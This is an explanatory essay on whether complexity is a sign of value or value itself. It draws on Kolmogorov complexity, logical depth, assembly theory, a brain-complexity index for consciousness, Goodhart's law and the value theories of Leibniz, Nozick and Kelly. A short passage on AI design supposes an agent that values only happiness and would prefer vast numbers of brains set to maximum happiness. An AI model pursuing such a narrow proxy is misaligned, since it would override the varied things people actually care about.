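# Complexity as an Indicator of Value and Complexity as Value Itself

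## What it means for complexity to indicate value or to be value

A thermometer reading of 39 °C is good evidence of a fever, but it is not the fever. Cooling the thermometer under a tap lowers the reading without making the patient any less ill.

Living beings, minds and works of culture are among the most complex things known, and they are also among the things people value most. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that complexity is what makes them good. Others think that a lot of complexity is a sign that something good is probably present, but that the good itself is something else, such as happiness or knowledge. In ordinary circumstances the two views support much the same choices, and people on either side would save a rainforest before a gravel pit. The views differ when somebody sets out to produce complexity on purpose. Someone who thinks complexity itself is good will count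 every increase as an improvement, other things being equal, while someone who thinks it is a sign will want to know whether the happiness, knowledge or other good increased too.

### Kinds of value

*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) defines final value as the value a thing has for its own sake, or as an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the idea by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is". Whatever the chain has reached at that point has final value, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from it.

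Many writers say "intrinsic value" instead of "final value", but O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, separates three meanings of the phrase: value that is not merely instrumental, value that depends only on a thing's non-relational properties, and value that exists whatever anyone thinks about it. A thing can have value in one of these senses without having it in the others. Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake, though its value comes from its history rather than its non-relational properties. A person who finds final value in complexity also doesn't have to believe that values exist independently of human attitudes. O'Neill's example is the emotivist, who thinks a value judgement expresses the speaker's feelings. An emotivist can still express approval of rainforests that outlast the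 human species.

A thing without final value can still be good because of its relation to something else that is good. It has instrumental value if it is a means to something good, as medicine is to health. It has evidential value, which the philosopher Ben Bradley calls signatory value, if it is a sign of something good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of medical test results that show a patient is healthy. The results are good, in a sense, but they don't make the patient healthy. C. I. Lewis used the term "inherent value" for the value a painting has because appreciating it would be good. Complexity could have all of these kinds of value at once. An intricate brain, for example, is both a means to thought and evidence that thinking is happening.

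Value that a thing derives from something else adds nothing to the total. If A is good only because it leads to Z, nothing of value is lost by reaching Z without A. So if all of complexity's value is derived, a simpler world with the same happiness, knowledge and friendship would be no worse than this one. If complexity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, that world would be worse.

Nearly all philosophers accept that a valuable thing is valuable because of its other features, which can be described without evaluating anything. A pleasant experience, for instance, is good because it is pleasant. Its goodness does not come from some further good thing, but it still depends on a feature of the experience. A feature that makes something valuable is called a value-making property. Many other features only accompany value-making properties. Every pleasant experience a human has had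 occurred in a body with a blood supply, but hardly anyone would say that the blood supply made the experience good. The dispute is over whether complexity makes things valuable, as pleasantness does, or only accompanies what makes them valuable, as the blood supply does.

### Four roles complexity could have

Complexity could be a mere sign of value or the whole of it, but it could also matter to value in some other way.

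1. Complexity is an indicator if its presence is evidence that something valuable is present, without being what makes that thing valuable. Astronomers who picked up an intricately structured radio signal would have some reason to suspect minds at the other end, and it is the minds that would matter.
2. Complexity is a necessary condition if nothing can have a certain value without it, although it has no value of its own. Perhaps only an intricate nervous system can feel pleasure.
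3. Complexity is a contributor if it makes a larger whole better, even though it is worth little or nothing alone. The intricacy of a fugue may improve the experience of a listener who follows it, while the same fugue playing to an empty hall does no good at all.
4. Complexity is the value itself if it is the value-making property, so that things are good in virtue of being complex. A rainforest would then be better than a plantation of a single tree species because it is more complex, even if nobody ever set foot in either.

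In *Value Theory*, Hurka explains the difference between a condition of value and a contributor to it through the view that a person's good is getting what she desires. On the usual version, the desire is a condition of value in something else but has no value itself, so the theory gives people no reason to acquire easily satisfied desires, such as the desire that grass be green. A contributor, by contrast, is part of the thing that is good. In 1903, G. E. Moore described wholes with such parts as "organic unities", whose value can differ from the sum of the values of their parts. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought very good, though he gave little value to consciousness by itself or to the object by itself.

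One can tell these roles apart by imagining that complexity changes while everything else stays fixed. If complexity is only an indicator, the change makes no difference to value. If it is a necessary condition, too little rules the value out, but complexity beyond the required amount adds nothing. If it is a contributor, the effect depends on what else is present. Every increase, taken by itself, is a gain only if complexity is the value itself.

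Moore also had a test, which was to imagine a thing as the only thing in existence and ask whether it would be good that it existed. For complexity, the obvious case is a universe with elaborate structure but no minds. As O'Neill reports, W. D. Ross thought a mindless universe would contain nothing good in itself, while Moore allowed it some value, though very little. Someone who gives complexity the fourth role has to agree with Moore at least, and probably has to give such a universe much more value than he did.

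The fourth role also has a stronger and a weaker version. Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, And Environmental Ethics*, defends the stronger one, on which a single property accounts for all value. On the weaker one, complexity is one value-making property among several. Hurka would presumably find the weaker version easier to accept, since he finds it hard to see all values reducing to a single one.

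### What "complexity" means

None of this can be settled until complexity is defined, and the definitions in use disagree sharply. Three strings, each a million digits long, show the disagreement. The first is the digit 1 repeated a million times. The second is random, generated by a million rolls of a fair four-sided die. The third is the genome of a small bacterium, with the digits 1 to 4 standing for the four DNA bases.

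Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. The repeated digit needs only a tiny program that prints "1" a million times. The program for the random string almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole string. The genome falls in between, though a good deal closer to the random string, because a program can shorten the stretches that recur but still has to list most of the sequence. Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard an object is to compress, so random strings get the highest scores.

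Logical depth, a notion of the physicist Charles Bennett, measures a program's running time instead of its length. An object's depth is the time that its shortest program, or a nearly shortest one, takes to produce it. Nearly shortest programs are included so that the result doesn't hinge on a program that is a few characters longer but enormously faster. The repeated digit is shallow because its short program finishes almost at once. The random string is also shallow because its program, though long, only copies out what it already contains. The genome is probably deep. Billions of years of mutation and selection shaped it, and a program that used the resulting patterns instead of just listing them would plausibly have to redo some of that work. Nobody can prove this for an actual genome, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program.

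Richness, the philosophers' candidate, is the hardest to define. It is roughly unified variety, meaning many different elements held together by a common order. Kelly starts by multiplying unity by variety, which gives the lowest score both to a blank canvas, which lacks variety, and to a purely random picture, which lacks unity. But as he points out, if variety is just lack of unity, one rises exactly as the other falls and their product never changes. He therefore measures the variety in the object and the unity in the best law-like explanation of that variety. For example, the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) all differ after the opening pair of ones, but they follow a single rule, that each is the sum of the two before it. His main example is living organisms. A human body has more than two hundred cell types, all made from the same molecular building blocks. By this standard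 the genome should score far higher than the other two strings, although Kelly offers no procedure for calculating richness.

Logical depth and richness give the same result for the three strings, but they are different properties. A computer can print a long run of Fibonacci numbers instantly, so the sequence is shallow, but it still has some richness.

The choice of definition matters most for random strings. Anyone who thinks complexity is good, and means Kolmogorov complexity, is committed to saying that television static is about as good as a picture can get. Defenders of complexity do not mean that. In an online discussion titled *complexity based moral values*, a participant sympathetic to the idea concedes that "something entirely random, we don't consider complex", and is then asked to define the word. Defenders usually mean organized complexity, which is low both for simple repetition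 and for randomness. Logical depth is one attempt to measure it, and richness is a less technical term for much the same idea.

### The complexity of value is a separate claim

The similar phrase "complexity of value" names a different thesis. *Complexity of Value*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, states it as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules cannot sum up what people care about. The usual example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and good reputation, and ends with "etc.", which the entry calls the tricky part.

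The thesis matters to people who design AI systems. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* says that an AI's goals would need to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing without observing human beings any further. Arbital's *Complexity of value* adds that the items on Frankena's list are not substitutes for one another. An agent that cared about happiness but not freedom would not pursue freedom as a means to happiness. It would prefer a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

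All of this concerns the length of the description of what people want, which is separate from the complexity of the things themselves. Someone with very complicated preferences may want some simple things, such as silence and a clear sky. A goal that can be stated in one line, such as winning at Go, can require extremely intricate play.

The two claims are in tension. Kelly's theory is that a thing is good to the extent that it is rich. If that one rule captured everything people care about, human values would be simple and the LessWrong thesis would be false. A person can still hold both views by saying that people care about many things, only some of which bear on what is really good. According to the LessWrong entry, the morally relevant values might form a manageable subset.

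### Goodhart's law

The thermometer example also helps introduce Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s he warned that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose a hospital ward begins to reward its nurses for low temperature readings, which until then were a good guide to how the patients were doing. A nurse can now earn the reward by treating the fever or, more quickly, by taking the temperature just after the patient has drunk iced water. The more the reward matters, the less anyone can learn from the readings.

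In discussions of the law, the quantity that people measure or pursue is called the proxy, U, and the quantity it stands in for is called the true value, V. Here U is the reading and V is the patient's health. The law can apply even if U was an excellent sign of V while nobody was trying to push it up or down. Once people try, U can fail in several distinct ways, depending on how they select for it, how far they push it and by what route.

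For complexity, U is some measure of how complex things are and V is final value. How much the law threatens a plan to maximize complexity depends on which of the four roles complexity has. If it is only an indicator, the threat is the same as on the hospital ward. If it is a necessary condition, the plan may produce many things that meet the condition but have no value. If it is a contributor, the plan may work until added complexity crowds out the rest of the whole. If complexity is the value itself, U and V are the same quantity and the law poses no threat, provided that the measure captures the complexity in question. This requirement is hard to meet. For example, someone who valued richness and had a machine maximize Kolmogorov complexity would get static.

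## Why complexity accompanies life, mind and culture in nature

Eyes, brains and languages became complex because small additions that worked tended to stay, not because anyone aimed at complexity. Eyes plausibly began as patches of light-sensitive cells. When such a patch sits in a shallow pit, the animal can tell roughly where light is coming from. A narrower opening gives it a dim image, and a lens gives it a sharp one. An animal that loses one of these parts sees worse and on average leaves fewer offspring, so natural selection preserves existing structures while mutations add new ones.

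Learning works similarly within a single life, by strengthening the brain connections that led to success. Cultural transmission passes what individuals learn to later generations. Violin makers, for example, copied instruments that sounded good, tried their own changes and dropped any that spoiled the sound. In each case, structure accumulates because it is useful to the organism or to the people who use it.

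### A common cause

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Life*, offer a way to make "does something" precise. They argue that living things stand out by using information about their surroundings to stay alive. A hurricane can sustain itself for days without sensing anything, while a bacterium detects where a nutrient is more concentrated and swims there. Researchers can test how much of an organism's information is useful by scrambling some of the correlations between the organism and its environment and checking whether survival suffers. In one model they review, some of a simulated forager's information doesn't help it survive. A little noise in its sensors doesn't change its expected lifetime, because the forager's size limits how much detail it can use. Past a certain level, more noise shortens that lifetime.

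The same pressures produce minds. An animal that moves around has to weigh hunger against danger, and a brain that combines smell, sight and memory does this better than a simple reflex. Pain and pleasure probably evolved because they steer animals away from injury and towards food, although nobody has a settled explanation of why the steering feels like anything. Minds also make knowledge, friendship and music possible.

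On this account, the long process of keeping what works produces complexity, and it separately produces minds and the good things they make possible. Complexity and value go together because they share a cause, much as shoe size and vocabulary go together in children because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, shoe size is almost useless for predicting vocabulary.

The true diagram is probably messier. A brain needs a great many connections to work, so there should also be an arrow from complexity to minds. Complexity would then be a necessary condition for some kinds of value as well as an indicator of them. Someone who thinks complexity itself is good can also accept all of the biology. On that view, the process at the top produces value by producing complexity, so no separate arrow is needed.

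### The slow growth law

Complex things usually have long histories. For logical depth, which measures complexity by running time, Bennett's slow growth law is the mathematical reason.

It relies on a more exact definition of depth, given in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time d can itself be compressed by at least s bits. For a genome, those s bits are ad hoc assumptions that any quick explanation of the sequence has to make, so a larger s makes such an explanation less believable.

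Under the law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Suppose a fast deterministic process with a short description did turn a shallow object into a deep one. A fast, nearly incompressible program can produce the shallow object. Running that program and then the process would produce the deep object quickly, and the combined program would also be nearly incompressible. By definition, a deep object has no such program. A random process could succeed by luck, since a series of coin tosses might happen to spell out a genome, but the probability roughly halves with each additional bit of significance.

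In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser (2007) proved versions of the law for two other forms of depth, one that uses very simple machines and one that limits programs to a practical amount of time. The connection between depth and slow production therefore doesn't depend on Bennett's particular definition.

A flask of sterile broth shows what the law would mean in nature. The second law of thermodynamics allows the broth to turn into bacteria overnight, but this never happens. But if a single bacterium gets in, the flask is cloudy by morning, because the bacterium already has depth and copying is fast. Similarly, a printer can produce in minutes a novel that took years to write. Depth is therefore a trace of a pattern's long history, though a particular copy may be new.

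In *Universal Ethics*, which makes depth a moral standard, Vidal and Delahaye say the law could have refuted spontaneous generation before anyone did an experiment. Spontaneous generation is the old belief that living things arise from dead matter within days. Their claim seems too strong. The theorem is about computations, so applying it to a flask means assuming that a night of chemistry does not amount to a very long computation, even though an enormous number of molecules react at the same time. It also means assuming that a bacterium is deep, which is plausible but unproven. The law is therefore more useful for explaining why spontaneous generation fails than for proving that it must fail.

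A deep object must have a long history, but an object with a long history need not be deep, as a billion-year-old lump of quartz shows. Something can also look complex without having much depth. Physicists often treat two statistical patterns as marks of a complex system: correlations between distant parts, and power laws, in which small events are common and huge ones are rare but not negligible. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) reports that neither pattern necessarily implies substantial depth.

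Depth is evidence of a long process, and on Earth the long processes that left the deepest traces seem to be evolution, learning and culture, which also produced the things people value. Depth is therefore a good sign of value among things with that kind of origin, but it may not be among things with a different one. An indicator's natural range is the set of cases in which people have observed complexity and value together, and in which nobody was aiming at complexity. The indicator might still work outside that range, but we have much less reason, from past cases, to expect it to. Two scientific tests, one for life and one for consciousness, show how researchers establish such a range.

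### The assembly index as a sign of life

Astrobiologists would like to recognize life beyond Earth without knowing in advance what it is made of. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for molecules too complicated to form by chance in detectable amounts. It measures a molecule's complexity by its assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from chemical bonds when any piece already built can be reused.

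Words make the counting easier to follow. "Banana" can be built from single letters in four joins, by joining A and N, joining two copies of AN, adding B to the front and adding A to the end. "Planet" also has six letters but takes five joins because none of them repeat. For molecules, the team's algorithm gives an index of 7 for the amino acid asparagine, 12 for tryptophan, another amino acid, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells.

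A high index proves little by itself, because a long chain of randomly chosen parts has one too. What chance can hardly do is make the same complicated molecule thousands of times over. Assembly theory, the framework around the index, therefore also counts copies. Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, gives the combined formula:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of molecule, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N is the total number of molecules in the sample. The formula adds up the contributions of all the kinds. A kind with only one copy contributes nothing, and each extra assembly step multiplies a kind's contribution by about 2.7. Counting copies stops random objects from getting the highest scores, much as running time does in logical depth.

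Marshall and colleagues simulated three million branching trees of possible joining steps to estimate how high a molecule's index can be before the molecule is unlikely to form by chance. At an index between 15 and 20, the probability of forming a particular molecule had dropped to about one in 10²³, which would make the molecule too rare for any instrument to detect. To measure the index in real samples, they used a tandem mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. A molecule with many different parts should give many different fragments. In more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks in the fragment data had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index, so the team used peak counts to estimate the index of unknown molecules.

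The living or life-made samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scottish whisky and Taxol, a cancer drug that comes from yew trees. The lifeless samples included quartz, granite and the products of the Miller–Urey experiment, which sends sparks through a mixture of simple gases. The team also tested coal, burned yeast and several samples whose origin it did not know during the analysis, including one from the Murchison meteorite. Only samples from living things had an index above about 15. Some samples from living things, including bay sediment and some of the whisky, did not reach that level, so a low index does not show that life is absent.

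In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) objected that some minerals score just as high. They calculated the index for clusters of atoms that probably form in water or molten rock before the surrounding crystal does. A cluster in ewingite, a rare uranium mineral, scored 20, and one in ilmajokite, a titanium silicate, scored 21. Ewingite forms when older minerals react with oxygen and water, so photosynthesis may have contributed to it indirectly, but ilmajokite forms with no biological influence. A more exact algorithm lowers both scores to 18. It also lowers the scores of most organic molecules by one or two, which would put the threshold at perhaps 13 or 14.

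Walker, Mathis and colleagues replied in *Experimental Measurement of Assembly Indices are Required to Determine The Threshold* (2024) that the theory predicts only that some threshold exists. The figure of 15 came from experiments on organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Mineral clusters have different building blocks and need their own scale, and nobody had measured their indices in a laboratory. Hazen's group answered in *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required'* (2024) that whether one threshold suits both organic and inorganic chemistry deserves more study.

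Walker and colleagues are right that 15 is an empirical figure, but their defence limits the threshold to covalent organic molecules. That is a much narrower claim than the 2021 paper's, which described complex, abundant molecules as "universal biosignatures" that would work whatever elements alien life contained. Walker now describes the threshold as a result about the water-based organic chemistry that the experiments covered, and she lists minerals among the problems still to solve.

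Even for organic molecules, the threshold may vary with the amount of material. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) puts the limit for lifeless chemistry at an index of about 13 in dilute laboratory samples and about 16 in a system with 1,000 moles of material, because more material creates more opportunities for complex molecules to form by chance. An ocean contains far more material, so by the same reasoning its limit should be higher still. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a direct test: chemists would try to make detectable amounts of high-index molecules in a single pot from simple, lifeless ingredients. The test excludes conditions so finely tuned that they yield only one compound. This rule is sensible because a chemist's deliberate synthesis of one complex molecule does not show that lifeless chemistry could produce it unaided.

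Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, compared about 100 million compounds in PubChem with some 525,000 natural products. At the same size, the PubChem compounds had higher assembly indices on average, and some of those with unusually high scores were synthetic drugs. A high reading on another planet could therefore come from molecules made in a factory rather than by an organism.

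They also showed that the choice of measure matters. Benzo[j]fluoranthene, a hydrocarbon found in meteorites, consists of repeating rings and has an assembly index of only 6. An older complexity measure, the Bertz score, ranks it equal to molecules that typically have an assembly index of 15. A life-detection test based on the Bertz score could therefore flag a lifeless meteorite as a promising sample.

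Using the index in space will be hard. *Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) notes that nearly all the molecules that planetary missions could detect fall below the threshold. Many missions will also carry simpler spectrometers than the 2021 experiment used. Rutter and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from data like theirs, cutting the error of the best basic method by about two thirds. The model tends to score high-index molecules too low, so it is more likely to miss life than to report life that isn't there.

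Simple molecules can also be strong evidence of life. In *A Discussion on the Chemical Origins of Life* (Rahm, Cleland and colleagues, 2026), the chemist Martin Rahm imagines a pool of concentrated N₄ on Saturn's moon Titan. This hypothetical molecule has only four atoms but would store so much energy that a pool of it could hardly collect without life or technology. Dirk Schulze-Makuch, another participant, replies that whatever made the N₄ would itself need complex molecules. The philosopher Carol Cleland worries more generally that nobody has a theory of which features all life must share, and that every known example comes from one planet.

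The 15-step threshold therefore has a fairly narrow natural range. It covers water-based organic chemistry on Earth and in one meteorite, and apart from Taxol, the molecules tested in the mixtures had roughly 300 to 500 times the mass of a hydrogen atom. Within that range the threshold indicates life, but showing that something is alive does not yet show that it has value. An extract of gut bacteria passes the test easily, and few people would say this settles how much the bacteria matter.

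### Brain complexity as a sign of consciousness

Doctors have a similar problem detecting consciousness in some survivors of severe brain injuries. A patient in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens their eyes but shows no sign of awareness. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows small, inconsistent signs, such as following a moving mirror with their eyes. Doctors who rely on behaviour can be misled, because a patient may be conscious but unable to move.

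The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, measures how the brain reacts to a magnetic pulse. A coil on the scalp delivers the pulse, and electrodes record the electrical response. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation. Researchers take the first 300 milliseconds of the response, estimate which parts of the cortex it came from, and use a statistical test to separate the effect of the pulse from background activity. This produces a grid of ones and zeros that shows where and when the cortex responded. A Lempel–Ziv algorithm, related to those used for ZIP files, then compresses the grid. As *Thermodynamics of consciousness* explains, researchers adjust the result for the grid's entropy, which depends on its proportion of ones to zeros, and usually keep the highest value across the stimulated sites.

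In dreamless sleep, the pulse tends to cause either a brief local reaction or one slow wave that looks much the same everywhere, and both compress well. In a waking brain, the activity spreads and different areas respond differently, so the grid is hard to compress. A high score therefore requires both connection and variety, an idea the designers took from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Random activity would also be hard to compress, but the statistical test removes most of what the pulse did not cause.

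Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first tested the index on 150 healthy volunteers and communicative brain-injured patients, all of whom could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, some were asleep or under anaesthesia and later reported no experience, and others were unresponsive but conscious, for example while dreaming. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* explains that the last group is important because a person under ketamine may look as unconscious as a person under propofol and still be having experiences.

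A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error in 150 people, but the team had chosen the cut-off to fit those same people. The next group of patients was a fairer test. The index was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, a sensitivity of 94.7%, and in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

A later study with new patients, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, got similar results with the same cut-off. Of the minimally conscious patients, 11 of 12 scored above it, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that unresponsive patients with high scores may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't show. This may well be right, but these patients cannot confirm it. Some of the high scores could be false positives, which the index cannot distinguish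 from true ones.

Hospitals have been slow to adopt the method. According to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, published in April 2026, the standard calculation needs at least 60 electrodes and demanding analysis, which may keep it out of routine use beyond academic centres. A simpler version, PCI-ST, needs fewer electrodes and much less computation, and its sensitivity was only slightly lower, at 91.9%. It may also be useful for more than diagnosis. In the studies reviewed, PCI-ST helped predict which patients would recover consciousness, and patients with higher scores before treatment responded better to repeated magnetic stimulation.

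PCI is best suited to human brains in states that people could later describe. Researchers have adapted the index for animals, using electrodes inside the brain, but an animal cannot report afterwards whether it was conscious. Within its natural range, PCI is probably the best example of complexity as an indicator of something that matters. It does not measure valence, meaning whether an experience is good or bad for the one who has it. A person in agony and a person enjoying a meal would presumably both score above 0.31.

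### Exceptions within nature

Neither complexity nor its link with value rises steadily from simpler organisms to more advanced ones, and genome size is the best-known example. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. An onion has about 16 billion, and *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a small fern from New Caledonia, has about 160 billion. The Japanese pufferfish, which has a brain, a heart and a skeleton, has roughly 400 million. The number of genes is hardly a better guide to complexity, since humans and the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* both have around 20,000 protein-coding genes.

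Much of the extra DNA in large genomes consists of sequences that spread by copying themselves into new places. They accumulate because they copy themselves well, whether or not they help the organism, so the explanation that links structure to usefulness doesn't apply to them. Old copies pick up different random mutations, which makes them harder to compress than exact repeats would be. An onion's genome therefore probably has higher Kolmogorov complexity than a human's. A defender of organized complexity can reasonably reply that genome length is not a good measure of how organized an onion is.

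Parasites are a harder case for the idea that complexity indicates value. Some have become simpler, because selection can also remove structure that is no longer useful. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut because they absorb food that their host has already digested. Other parasites are very complex. *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes the deadliest form of malaria, takes different forms in the mosquito, the human liver and the blood. It also has about 60 versions of a gene for a protein that it displays on the surface of infected blood cells, and it evades the immune system by switching between them. Selection preserved this complexity because it helps the parasite reproduce, and the disease it causes kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children.

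## Theories on which complexity itself makes things good

Philosophers have developed several theories on which some kind of organized complexity itself makes things good, the oldest of which goes back more than three hundred years. Anyone who accepts such a theory has to find some good in the malaria parasite, but they can still want to eradicate it, since a child is far more complex than the parasites that kill her. The theories differ on what the organization consists in and how much room to leave for other goods.

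### Leibniz's best possible world

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz believed that a perfect God would create the best of all possible worlds, so he had to explain what makes one world better than another. In a passage of the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that Kelly quotes, he answers that the most perfect world is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". The hypotheses are the world's laws, and the phenomena are everything that happens under them. Newton's law of gravitation is a good illustration, although Leibniz distrusted it, because one short equation covers falling apples, the tides and the return of comets.

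*Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025), a collection of quotations, reproduces Leibniz's reason for insisting on simple laws. If someone scatters ink dots over a page at random, some equation will describe a line through all of them in order, just as some equation will trace the outline of any face. Every world that God could have made would therefore follow some rule, but when the rule is extremely complicated, whatever obeys it "passes for random". This is close to the modern idea of Kolmogorov complexity. By Leibniz's standard, a universe of television static does badly because its laws would be as long as the list of its events, and a universe that repeats one event forever does badly because so little happens in it.

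The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics* discusses a 1715 letter in which Leibniz defined perfection as harmony, or "identity in variety". He added that one could also call perfection the degree to which a thing is worth contemplating. It is unclear which description explains the other. If a rich world is good because it rewards contemplation, its value is what C. I. Lewis called inherent, and richness is not good for its own sake. If it rewards contemplation because it is already good, richness can be good for its own sake. Leibniz thought that God contemplates everything, so he had little need to choose between these explanations.

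Leibniz also expected the best world to contain the most happiness, as an article in the Church Times points out, so he did not judge worlds by richness alone. The article finds support for his other expectations in modern physics, citing Einstein on the simplicity of natural laws and Murray Gell-Mann on the variety of complex structures that they produce. Such remarks are evidence that this world is rich by Leibniz's standard, but not that richness makes a world good, and physics could hardly provide evidence of that.

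### Nozick's organic unity

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned a similar idea into a general theory of value in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He proposed that a thing's final value is, for the most part, its degree of organic unity, or unity in diversity. Wang (2007) explains in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* that this degree rises with either the diversity of a thing's parts or how tightly they are unified, if the other stays the same. Diverse parts are harder to unify, so it is difficult to have a lot of both. A string quartet has both, whereas four violinists holding the same note have little diversity, and four practising different pieces in the same room have no unity.

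Moore used the phrase "organic unity" differently from Nozick. Moore's principle of organic unities concerns how the values of parts add up, and Hurka distinguishes two readings of it in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*. On Moore's own reading, parts keep their value when they enter a whole, and the whole can have additional value of its own. On the other reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the parts can become more or less valuable when they enter the whole. Neither reading identifies which wholes are good, whereas Nozick's theory specifies the structure that a good whole has.

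As evidence for his theory, Nozick argued that organic unity best explains how people already rank artworks, scientific theories and organisms, according to *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021). *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* (Milburn, 2017) reports that the ranking that includes organisms runs from rocks through plants and simpler animals to people. Nozick could put people at the top without making consciousness a separate good, because he thought that consciousness unifies. Someone who hears a friend's voice, sees her face and remembers yesterday's quarrel experiences all of this as one situation. He considered self-consciousness, or being an "I", an especially tight form of unity. But if consciousness is valuable only as a way of unifying, a machine that integrated information just as tightly and felt nothing would presumably be as valuable as a person.

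Some of the rankings are surprising. Nozick placed a redwood above a mouse, which Simon Hailwood, who wrote a book on Nozick, defends by appealing to the tree's age and size. Milburn suggests that Nozick may have been wrong about the mouse, or that trees and mice belong to different realms and cannot be compared. Nozick thought many comparisons between realms are impossible because different relations unify the things in each. His example was a musical performance and a vinyl record of it. The record's grooves correspond to the sounds, but the relations that unify the music do not make the record an especially unified physical object. Logical depth cannot easily capture this difference. If the grooves and the sounds are both stored as digits, a short program can convert one into the other, so their depths should be nearly the same.

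Wang reports that Nozick would have been more than happy if organic unity explained 90 percent of the variation in final value, and that he thought 60 percent would be a significant start. Nozick also didn't want the theory to favour neat works over sprawling ones. He counted the range and importance of a novel's themes as part of the diversity it unifies, even in a novel like *War and Peace*, which Henry James had dismissed as a loose, baggy monster. He thought Picasso's line drawings, which consist of only a few strokes, showed that not all of this diversity has to be visible in the work.

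A concentration camp is a harder case for the theory because it may be very tightly organized. Nozick replied that the camp has disvalue, or negative value, because its aim is to destroy organic unity. A volcano can destroy just as much, but it has no aim, so it does not get disvalue for the same reason. The reply keeps the theory consistent, but it may not give the right reason for condemning the camp. Most people would say the camp is evil because of what its prisoners suffer.

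Nozick also used the theory to explain why anyone should be moral if they could get away with being immoral. Caring for a valuable thing, or celebrating it, joins a person to it, which creates a further organic unity. Someone who destroys it breaks that connection and leads a less valuable life, even if they never notice the loss. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* calls this a modest solution, because a contented thief may not care how valuable his life is.

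Nozick thought that values were objective, but not that they would exist without people. He compared them with numbers, which people may have brought into existence, though nobody can decide whether 97 is prime. He suggested that people likewise choose that there be values, but that their character doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

Nozick put all of this forward tentatively, writing that he did not think it important to believe his own explanations correct. In *An Interview with Robert Nozick*, Sanchez (2001) asked him how organic unity fitted with the evolutionary approach to ethics in his latest book. Nozick replied that a philosopher facing such a hard problem can either add something to an old view or try a new approach. Critics have mostly complained that the theory is vague. Wang reports Hailwood's objection that Nozick never explained in enough detail how unity and diversity are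 related.

### Kelly's formula

Kelly set out to explain exactly that. His first formula, R = UV (richness is unity times variety), is the one that fails if variety is merely lack of unity. To define U and V, he uses the philosophers' distinction between a determinable, such as colour, and its determinates, such as scarlet and navy blue. A thing is more varied in colour the more colours it has, and more unified in colour the fewer it has. Suppose, then, that a house is painted in k colours. If its variety is k and its unity is simply lack of variety, or 1/k, then

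R = UV = (1/k) × k = 1

The answer is the same for a plain white house and for one with a hundred colours, so the formula measures nothing.

Kelly first considers measuring unity and variety over different features, so that richness is R_w = U_u V_v. Here w is the whole thing, u is the set of features in which it should be unified, and v is the set in which it should be varied. A group of red-haired Americans, for example, is unified in citizenship and hair colour and varied in most other ways. But the formula doesn't determine which features belong in which set, so the group's shared hair colour adds to its richness if hair colour belongs in u and reduces it if hair colour belongs in v.

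His eventual solution comes from Leibniz, who had asked for simplicity in the laws and richness in what the laws produce:

R_w = U_explanation × V_explanandum

The explanandum is the thing to be explained. Unity and variety no longer cancel out, because they belong to different things. Kelly's Fibonacci example is a list of 17 numbers ending in 1,597. One could explain why the numbers appear on the page by describing how the printer copied them, or how Kelly learned them at school. Neither explanation captures the pattern, but the rule of adding the last two numbers to get the next one does.

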